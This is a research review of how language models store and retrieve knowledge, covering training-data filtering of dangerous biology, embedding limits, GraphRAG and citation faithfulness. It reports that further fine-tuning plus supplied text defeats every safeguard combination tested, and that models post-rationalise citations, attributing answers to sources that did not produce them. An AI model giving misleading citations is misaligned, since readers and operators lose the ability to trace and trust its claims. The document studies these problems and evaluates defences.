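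The filtered models learned little about the subject. On questions where they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

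The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, in as many as 10,000 steps, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this text as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect by adding documents with false information about the subject, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught the vocabulary and style of the field.

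#### What the filtered models did with the text in front of them

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one in two ways. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question, while in the open-book version it also saw the summary that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the models trained on everything did well on the open-book questions.

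Filtering had therefore removed the facts but not the ability to use them. This is roughly what Drexler would want from a service with an external store, since a model that could not use unfamiliar entries would be useless. It also means that a filtered model can still use the removed facts if its store contains them. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at the open-book questions, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

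### Limiting what one service knows

The safety case for stores includes the claim that operators can give each service only the knowledge its task requires. On this evidence, the developer has to keep a subject out of the training text or the loss, and the operator also has to keep it out of the entries the service can read. A permit checker with no access to the authority's personnel files can still reveal a name it learned in training, and one trained on carefully filtered text will repeat the name if a search returns it.

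O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining both controls. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could keep sensitive scientific knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The same model could then help a vaccine researcher with material that it could not give to an anonymous customer. The company would have to know who its users are and keep the weights private, because anyone can connect published weights to any store, including the open web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model would probably add little danger where the text is easy to find, since a person could run the same search without it.

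Filtering takes only a small share of the compute used in a training run, but each new set of forbidden subjects requires another run. If the route planner, the permit checker and the drivers' assistant each had to lack something different, the authority would have to train three models from scratch. Limited memory models could in principle share one set of weights and use three databases. Zhao and colleagues have this kind of control in mind when they argue that a restaurant chain's customer service agent should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine or property law. But their small models still completed more than a third of the T-REx statements without a database, so a developer who must keep a subject out would be safer also removing text about it from the training data.

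Inference remains a problem for both methods, because a model can sometimes work out a fact it has never read from others it has, and stronger models can do this more often. O'Brien and colleagues did not aim for the strongest possible models, and stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the questions on the original test. Their results show that models of this size do not recover a missing body of specialised biology by themselves. A frontier model that reasons for hours over the general biology left in its training text might recover more of it, and the only way to find out is to filter the training text of such a model and test it.

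## Do working systems store meaning as vectors or as text?

Most of the stores that language models use still hold text. In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler calls chunks of text a crude way to represent knowledge, partly because each chunk is cut off from its context. In *Large Knowledge Models*, he urges researchers to develop lasting stores in latent space. Such stores are scarce in 2026, but this does not refute him, because he sets no date. Several groups have built systems that resemble parts of his design, and others have measured how well embeddings work in practice.

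### Embeddings as an index

As Drexler notes, ordinary RAG uses the embedding as the key and gives the reader model only the passage. The reader model could not interpret the embedding anyway, because a different network produced it.

The passages hold the knowledge, and the embeddings help the system find it. If the road authority lost every embedding, its engineers could compute them again from the passages. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) built a plain RAG index for one test collection in 135 seconds. If the authority lost the passages, the system could still use the embeddings to find which entries had resembled a question, but it would have no text to give the reader model.

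Drexler's complaint about chunks describes a real fault. A notice might name the bridge in its first paragraph and give the weight limit in its third. If the system splits the notice between those paragraphs, the passage with "30 tonnes" no longer mentions the bridge. A search for the bridge may miss that passage, and a reader model that received it could not identify the bridge. Copying the notice's title into every passage would fix this case, and the store would still hold text.

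### The size of a passage

An English token averages about four characters, so a passage of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, takes about 400 bytes. The table compares this with the size of a 1,024-number embedding at several levels of precision.

| Form of a 100-token passage | Bytes | Size relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 400 | 1 |
| One embedding, four bytes per number | 4,096 | 10 |
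| One embedding, two bytes per number | 2,048 | 5 |
| One embedding, one byte per number | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| One embedding, one bit per number | 128 | 0.3 |
| One embedding per token, two bytes per number | 204,800 | 512 |
| One embedding per token, cut to 128 numbers of one byte | 12,800 | 32 |

An embedding with one bit per number is smaller than the text, but it can serve only as a key for finding the text, which must still be stored. Even at full precision, embeddings barely distinguish 30 tonnes from 40, and rounding makes this worse. A RAG entry whose embedding uses two bytes per number takes 2,448 bytes, and the embedding accounts for more than four-fifths of that. Operators of large search systems therefore shrink their embeddings. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that most embeddings for web-scale search have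 fewer than 1,000 numbers or use rounded ones, while the largest in research have about 4,096.

Storing one embedding per token comes closer to the bundles that Drexler proposes, but engineers usually shorten these embeddings too. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) gives 3,072 numbers as an example of an embedding's size inside a modern foundation model, and 128 as an example of the size that other programs work with.

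A store of 21 million such passages, as many as Lewis and colleagues cut from Wikipedia, would take 8.4 gigabytes as text. One embedding per passage, at two bytes per number, would take 43 gigabytes, and one per token would take 4.3 terabytes. Many companies could afford the disks for any of these, so size alone does not rule out storing vectors, but it is no reason to store them either. Among machine-native forms, only Drexler's 2021 graph with a shared list of embeddings might take less space than text. At the bridge sentence's rate of 35 bytes for 14 words, 75 words would take about 190 bytes, but rounding each embedding to one on the list would lose some precision.

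### What one embedding per passage can find

A single embedding has limits even as an index. Weller and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University proved one of these limits with an argument about how many things fit into a space.

1. Take n documents, and suppose that any k of them might be the complete answer to some question.
2. For each such set, there has to be a query embedding that scores every document in the set above every document outside it, by a clear gap of 2γ.
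3. The query embeddings for two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, because each one favours a document that the other ranks lower.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query embedding. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the small ones.

The number of possible sets can't exceed the number of balls, so the embeddings need at least this many dimensions:

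d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The road authority's 200 bridges form 19,900 pairs. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the formula requires only 5 numbers per embedding. The requirement becomes much larger when each answer contains many documents. A million documents with 100 per answer require 425 numbers per embedding, and 100 million documents with 1,000 per answer require 5,217, more than the largest embeddings have. However, the proof assumes that every possible set of documents could be an answer, and almost no random set of 1,000 documents would answer a question that a person would ask.

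To find the best case, Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 45 numbers per embedding, this worked for up to 626 documents. They fitted a curve to these results and estimated a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 numbers per embedding and 250 million for 4,096. These estimates are only a rough guide because both sizes are far beyond 45.

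#### A simple test that embeddings fail

They also built a test called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents describe invented people and the things they like, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing. Each question has exactly two correct people. All the correct answers come from a group of 46 people, and nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group are the answer to some question. Recall at 100 is the share of the correct documents that appear in the first 100 results.

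| Method | Recall at 2 (%) | Recall at 10 (%) | Recall at 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, one embedding per document | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding, one per document | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever, one per document | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one per token | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25, a formula that scores matching words | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

Matching words works so well here because the questions repeat the words of the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25 lost nearly 90% of its score on a version with only the 46 documents and did worse than most of the models with one embedding per document. Weller and colleagues also put the original 46 documents and all 1,000 questions into one prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered every question correctly.

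The dimension argument does not explain the low scores. Weller and colleagues found that embeddings of 12 numbers could separate all the pairs among 46 documents when optimized directly, yet models with thousands of numbers failed. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the stored embeddings fixed and, for each question, searched directly for the query embedding that would rank the right documents highest. On nearly all of its 20 datasets, the best query embeddings found at least 95% of the right documents. Trained encoders, which have to derive the query embedding from the words of the question, rarely found more than half and often found less than a quarter. After further training on LIMIT, one Qwen3 model found every right document for the questions it had trained on but 6.8% for new ones.

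The 95% figure makes the stored embeddings look better than they are, because the search for the best query embedding used the right answers. The search could adjust at least 768 numbers and often had to favour only a few documents, so a suitable query embedding will usually exist whether or not any encoder could derive it from the question. But the comparison shows that larger stored embeddings would not help much by themselves. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task that a small network could do perfectly, and proved that a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary gradient training under certain conditions, would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it.

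Retrieval works better with one embedding per token than with a single embedding per document. In the tests by Wikum and colleagues, GTE-ModernColBERT found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions after training on others. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some ranking tasks a single embedding must be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings of polynomial size is enough. These results support Drexler's choice of bundles over single embeddings. However, a store with billions of bundles needs a fast first search. *LEMUR* (2026) speeds up the search over sets of embeddings by reducing each set to one embedding. A latent store that did the same could miss the right bundles for some of the same reasons as RAG.

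### Models that read vectors

Drexler names Large Concept Models among the recent advances that point towards his proposal. Meta presented the idea in December 2024, and *The Future of AI* (2025) explores its potential. A Large Concept Model represents each sentence as one embedding. It predicts the embedding of the next sentence instead of the next token, and a decoder turns that embedding into words. A later model, ConceptLM, predicts units that each cover several tokens. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports that ConceptLM's advantage over an ordinary model grew as training sequences lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

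These models support Drexler's view that machines can work on meaning in larger units than words. Their embeddings exist only while the model runs, so the models are not stores. Someone could save the sentence embeddings of a whole library, but would have to show that other systems could use them.

#### A trained cache for each collection

While a language model reads a document, it computes vectors for every token in every layer and keeps them in memory until it has finished answering. This cache is the model's own version of the document. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to cache 128,000 tokens. At that rate, a passage of 100 tokens would take tens of megabytes.

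Their method replaces the cache with a much smaller one, a cartridge, which they train once for each collection of documents.

1. They freeze the language model, so that training can change only the numbers in the cartridge.
2. They show the model short sections of the documents, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and have it generate questions and answers about them.
3. They adjust the cartridge until the model gives nearly the same probabilities to each next token with the cartridge alone as it does with the section in front of it.

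The questions in the second step made a large difference. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge only to reproduce the text, the model could recite the documents almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it answered other kinds of question badly. With the full method, cartridges matched the quality of a model given the whole text, while using 38.6 times less memory on average and letting a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

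Cartridges can be combined. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on each of four companies' annual reports and loaded them in pairs without further training. The model did better on questions that required both reports than it did with one cartridge or with as much of the text as fitted into its input.

This is the best evidence that a machine-native form can beat text when a model answers many questions about the same documents. But a cartridge lacks most of what Drexler wants from a store. It has no separate entry for the bridge that a clerk could change or link to a source. If the load limit changed, the authority would have to retrain the cartridge. Training took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors for a model with 8 billion weights. A model with different layers could not load the cartridge. The text also has to exist first, since the questions and answers come from it, and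 the text is far smaller than the cartridge. Even a cache 39 times smaller than the one for the large Llama model would take around a million bytes per passage.

#### One vector pair per fact

*KBLaM* (Knowledge Base augmented Language Model; Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a large knowledge model. It converts each fact from a set of documents into a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The language model compares its own internal vectors with the keys and takes in the values directly, so the vectors serve as both index and content, and the model never reads the facts as text.

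KBLaM keeps each fact as a separate object. Wang and colleagues report that they can update the facts without retraining the model, and that the system gives some insight into how the model uses them. If the road authority used KBLaM, a clerk's change to the load limit would require a new pair of vectors for one fact. The added computation grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas if the model reads the facts as text, it grows with the square of the text's length.

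KBLaM's main weakness is scale. Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 facts into a model with 8 billion weights on a single processor. That is more than enough for the authority's 200 bridges, but the database that the Cornell group built from Wikipedia for its limited memory models had 54.6 million facts, about 5,000 times as many. KBLaM also starts from facts already reduced to entity, relation and value, so its vectors probably add little of the nuance that Drexler expects latent space to preserve. Its encoder starts out as a general sentence model, but the layers that convert the encoder's output into keys and values have to suit one particular language model.

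### GraphRAG and its graph of words

Like a QNR corpus, GraphRAG stores knowledge as nodes and links. In Microsoft's version, a language model reads every passage and writes down the entities and relations it finds, such as (bridge, load limit, 30 tonnes). A program groups closely linked entities into communities, and the language model summarizes each community. The nodes, links and summaries are all text. The system usually computes embeddings for them too, but again uses the embeddings only for retrieval.

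Graphs should help most with questions that require several documents. For example, a haulier might ask which bridges a certain engineer inspected last year are too weak for a 36-tonne lorry. One document may list the inspections and others the load limits, and a similarity search could easily miss some of these documents.

Han and colleagues compared plain RAG with several graph methods, using the same reader model, embedding model and passage length. Most questions in Natural Questions need a single fact, while the other two tests require facts from several places. Scores on the first two tests measure how closely the answer's wording matches the reference answer, and the score on the last is the percentage of correct answers.

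| Method | What the reader model receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Graph facts alone | Entity and relation triples | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Graph facts with text | Triples and their source passages | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | Entities, relations and detailed summaries | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
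| HippoRAG2 | Passages that a graph helped to find | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

The reader model did worst when it received only the graph's facts, partly because the graph contained only about two-thirds of the answers to the Natural Questions and HotpotQA questions. HippoRAG2 did best on the questions that require several facts. It uses the graph to choose passages and gives the reader model their original wording, so the graph is a better index and the content is still text.

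Other comparisons also find smaller gains than the early reports suggested. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) faults earlier evaluations for using questions unrelated to the documents and for biases in how language models judged the answers. After correcting for both, it found much smaller gains for three GraphRAG methods. Han and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two summaries. Reversing the order of the summaries sometimes reversed its choice. *LinearRAG* (2025) measured how much of the retrieved material was relevant to the question. Graph methods scored between 36.9% and 54.6%, compared with 62.9% for plain RAG, because loose links in the graph brought in side issues. The paper promotes its own graph method, so its researchers had little reason to favour plain RAG.

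A graph also takes longer to build. Han and colleagues spent 5,560 seconds building Microsoft's version and 7,702 building the graph of simple facts, compared with 135 for plain RAG. On a test with long documents, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, compared with 32.9 million for plain RAG.

The case for graphs may improve with better models, however. With a larger reader model, plain RAG answered 65.8% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly. Adding a graph built by GPT-4o-mini raised this to 71.2%, and one built by the stronger GPT-4o raised it to 75.1%. Both models are old now, and a 2026 model would probably leave fewer facts out of the graph. But an agent that searches repeatedly can use the results of each search to choose the next, which may give it much of what a graph provides. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this question. In Han and colleagues'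 experiments, repeated searching helped plain RAG, but graph methods usually kept their lead on questions that require several facts.

These results bear only indirectly on QNRs, whose nodes could record more than a short phrase and whose training would penalise omissions. But the missing third shows how easily translating text into a graph can lose a fact that someone later asks for, and anyone who had discarded the text could not recover it.

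### When the encoder changes

Text has lasted partly because any language model and any literate person can read it. Many agents in 2026 rely on this when they search files and the web with ordinary tools and read the results as text. An embedding is useful only with the model that produced it, or with one trained to match. This makes the objection that representations drift, which a reader raised against Drexler's 2022 post, a serious one.

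Languages change too, but usually slowly enough for people to cope. An engineer can still read an inspection report from 1985 and work out an outdated term from its context. Embeddings change all at once when developers replace the encoder, and people can't tell from the numbers alone what they used to mean.

RAG operators already face this problem, since a new encoder makes the whole index obsolete. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes a small trained layer that translates new query embeddings into the old space, so the old index can stay in use. In tests on text collections and on a million images, this kept 95–99% of the search quality of a complete rebuild and cut recomputation more than a hundredfold.

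Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that adapters should be compared with the old encoder, which often does nearly as well as the new one. In a typical upgrade, the old encoder found 83.4% of the right documents in its first ten results and the new one found 88.1%. The old encoder therefore had 94.7% of the new one's quality, so an adapter that reached 94% would be worse than no upgrade. On this pair, an adapter that rotates one space onto the other reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. Across all the pairs they tested, adapters beat the old encoder only between two sizes of the same Qwen3 embedding model, and that gain was too small to matter.

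The results of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues are a problem for Drexler's hope that stores will use latent spaces that systems can share or translate between. If translation between two ordinary text encoders loses a third or more of the search results, it is not nearly precise enough to carry a load limit from one store to another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that larger models will have more similar representations, and the encoders in that typical upgrade are small, so translation between larger encoders might lose less. The Qwen3 result is compatible with the hypothesis, but models from the same developer might match for other reasons, such as similar training data.

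An operator can spread out the work of upgrading to a new encoder. In the method that did best in most of the tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the old index retrieves candidates for each question, and the new encoder re-encodes and ranks only those. In the typical upgrade, the results came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's after only 26.4% of the documents had been re-encoded. The operator still has to re-encode every document before retiring the old index, which takes days of processor time for hundreds of millions of documents.

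All of this is possible only because RAG systems keep the text. A latent store could also keep the text for knowledge that came from documents, which would add only about 0.2% to the size of a bundle with one full embedding per token. But conclusions that machines had reached in latent space would have no original text. A machine could write them out in words as a backup, but by Drexler's own account the words would lose some of the meaning, and rebuilding the store from them after a change of encoder would make that loss permanent.

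## Can an answer be traced to the store?

Most working stores hold text, so a clerk at the road authority can open one and read it. In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler also expects people to examine a system's reasoning and trace it to its sources. Calling a store "inspectable" conflates three things that a person might want to know.

| Question | At the road authority | In ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|
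| What does the store hold? | A clerk opens the entry and reads "30 tonnes". | Anyone with access can find out, since the store is text. |
| What did the system fetch? | A log lists the passages that the assistant received with a driver's question. | The operator can find out by keeping a log. |
| What did the answer rest on? | The assistant's "30 tonnes" came from the notice, or from somewhere else. | The model supplies a citation, which is more generated text. |

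Suppose a driver had asked about the bridge before the engineers found corrosion. The notice in the store gave the limit as 40 tonnes, and so did the documents in the model's training data. The assistant answers, "The limit is 40 tonnes", and cites the notice. It may have taken the figure from the notice, or it may have produced the figure from its weights and then attached the matching passage. The driver sees the same answer and citation either way.

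This doesn't matter to the driver, since the notice supports the figure. But an engineer about to change the notice needs to know whether the answer will change too, and the citation can't show that.

### Citation faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the property that the engineer needs citation faithfulness. If the model cites document a for a statement s, the citation is faithful when three conditions hold:

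1. Document a is among those the system retrieved.
2. Document a supports s.
3. Document a had a causal effect on s.

Most evaluations check only whether a citation is correct, meaning that the document supports the statement. A citation can be correct without being faithful if the model already has the answer and then looks for a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

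Researchers cannot directly observe a cited document's causal effect on an answer, but they can test its consequences. Changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer, or at least how the model reaches it. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant material on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations.

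1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions with the help of five Wikipedia passages, and cited passages for particular phrases.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage in place, and checked whether the model now cited that passage for the phrase.

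When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The figure rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract claims that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is too strong because the researchers had planted the phrase in those passages. The percentages also cover only the answers that repeated the original phrase, which were about two-thirds of the total.

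#### Repeating the test with a control

The experiment had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer.

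In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among its passages.

The control mattered most where the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited such passages somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations. Whether this affects the 55% in the earlier study depends on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched each citation to its phrase. For passages that the system had retrieved but the model had not cited, the control rate was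 zero, so the planted words caused every change.

The table gives the share of statements whose citation moved to such a passage. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Other groups had trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Question set | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
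|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On Natural Questions and HAGRID, about one in seven of Qwen's citations followed the planted words, far below the 57% for Command R+. The citation rules may explain part of the gap. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the planted passage without dropping the original, whereas Qwen had to choose between them.

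Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's citations were less faithful. The experiment probably could not have detected a change of less than about seven percentage points. The agents also received five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, so they might behave differently in normal use. Still, the result is consistent with the reward, which was the same whether the agent cited the right passage or the wrong one.

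Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon summary could be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words now appear there. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. I would add that a moved citation does not show that the answer came from the model's weights, since the model may have read the Ledger article and mislabelled it.

 

For the engineer the practical result is the same either way, because the citation does not reliably record where the answer came from.

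### When the retrieved text cannot settle the question

Sometimes no citation could be faithful, because the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient when someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. The answer need not be true, so the old 40-tonne notice is sufficient context for a question about the bridge even though it is out of date. The old and new notices together are sufficient only if they carry dates, because without dates nothing shows which one applies.

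A model that relied on its store would decline to answer when the context was insufficient. To see whether models do this, Joren and colleagues had to label thousands of cases as having sufficient or insufficient context. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 115 difficult examples that people had labeled, and it agreed with the labels 93% of the time. They then used it to sort the questions in three test collections. In Musique, a collection whose questions require several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

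The models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is an improvement, because retrieval let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the context was insufficient, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

In tests by Joren and colleagues, language models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the retrieved passages gave insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model could supply the rest. Joren and colleagues think that most came from what the models had learned in training. Such answers help the user, but they can't be fully traced to the store because they rest at least partly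 on knowledge that no one can look up.

Refusing every question with insufficient context would also discard the correct answers that models give to some of them. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted a mistake. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions that the system still answered, for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though the label added nothing for Gemma on Musique. Models further trained on examples with the answer "I don't know" still made up answers more often than they abstained. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at judging when to abstain.

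### Audits of products that people use

Consumer products have much larger stores, often the whole web, and their makers decide how much of the search to show. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They asked each assistant 30 common questions in 14 languages and told it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

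Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to it.

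A list of sources is not a record of what the assistant used. Asked in Dutch about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but do not support the claims.

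The broadcasters have a stake in these results because they compete with the assistants for readers. Their request for particular sources may also have provoked some of the false attributions. But the journalists were well placed to check whether their own organisation had published what an assistant attributed to it. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems also fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, a result that a hostile auditor would be unlikely to seek. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% of questions. This greater willingness to answer makes the lack of abstention in the tests by Joren and colleagues more worrying.

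#### Deep-research products

Deep-research products search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited five of them in August 2025, along with several ordinary AI search products, using 303 questions. They split every answer into statements and recorded two things for each pair of statement and source: whether the statement cites the source (C) and whether the source supports the statement (S). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, which gives two measures:

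citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

Suppose the road authority's assistant makes three statements. It correctly cites the load-limit notice for the limit of 30 tonnes. It cites the painters' notice for the starting date, but that date is in the load-limit notice. It also cites the painters' notice for a claim about lorries using the ring road, which neither notice mentions. One of the three citations is accurate, so citation accuracy is 33%. The notices support two of the statements, and the assistant cited the right notice for one of those, so thoroughness is 50%. One statement in three is unsupported.

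| Product | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) | Relevant statements with no supporting source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 |

GPT-5 with ordinary web search reached a citation accuracy of only 31.4%, so how a product searches and writes seems to matter a good deal, even among products with the same model name.

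The last column deserves some doubt. In *DeepTRACE*, a Perplexity report averages about 30 statements, of which about 7 are relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those have no support, there is less than one supported relevant statement per report on average. Yet each report has about six citations, and 58% of citations are rated accurate. Most of the accurate citations would then belong to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, which is odd. A language model judged whether statements were supported, and its judgements had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's on 100 cases. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text and 50.3% in its table.

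The better products scored in a similar range or higher on other benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. On another, with 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

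These audits all measure whether citations are correct, not whether the answer depended on the source, so even a product with 100% citation accuracy could have written its report from its model's weights and found the references later.

Few readers would catch the errors. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Traceability will therefore depend mostly on automatic checks.

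### Checking citations automatically

The simplest check is whether a reference exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* does this for the web addresses that commercial models and research agents cite, because benchmarks that judge whether sources support claims had not checked whether the addresses exist. *BizSage* (2026) presents a research system for business studies. It compared references from this system and two rivals with CrossRef, a registry of publications, and had people review those without a match. The audit found no invented references among the system's 894, five from one rival and two from the other. These are the developers' own results, but invented references seem to be a small problem in all three systems. Irrelevant references were a larger problem, as about 40% of the real publications cited by the rival with five invented references came from unrelated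 fields.

Checking whether the source supports the claim is harder, especially when several AI agents pass material along. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each sentence in a report back through the agents to find where an error entered. Suppose one agent at the road authority reads the engineers' report, a second summarises it and a third answers the driver. If the second agent drops the reference, the third may receive a correct figure of 30 tonnes with no source. If the second keeps the reference and the third leaves it out, the driver sees the same answer, but the engineers have to fix a different agent. In two of the three systems studied, made-up content was the main problem early in the chain and citation errors were the main problem later. In the third system, made-up content was the main problem at every stage.

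*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents leave no trace from which a person could reconstruct the steps between evidence and claim. An operator can get part of that trace by experiment. To test the citation for the bridge, the engineers could change the notice to 25 tonnes in a private copy of the store and ask the question again. If the assistant still answers 30, its answer did not depend on that notice alone. The test can mislead when two passages give the same limit, because the model may have used the notice the first time and the other passage the second, so the engineers would have to change both.

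Such tests need at least one extra run for each citation they check, which is practical for load limits but probably not for every sentence in a long report. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planted phrases during training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted phrase, but they have not trained a model this way. Because they always put the phrase at the end of a passage, a model might just learn to discount the last few words.

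#### Building the link into the system

Developers can also use conventional software to link a fact to its source. The assistant could write a sentence with a gap for the limit, and the software could fill the gap from the bridge's entry and print the entry's number beside the figure. The figure would then always come from the store. This works for values that the system copies unchanged, but it would not work for a judgement such as whether a damaged lorry should attempt the crossing.

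The limited memory models that Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained come close to making answers about simple facts traceable to the store, because each lookup and its result appear in the text. But more than two-thirds of the statements in the biographies the best model wrote lacked support, and the model could in principle write a different value from the one it had just looked up.

### Tracing a conclusion through several steps

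Drexler's large knowledge model would keep its provenance records after an answer is given, whereas ordinary RAG usually doesn't keep its citations. But when a language model derives a new conclusion and records which entries it used, that record can be unfaithful, just as a RAG citation can.

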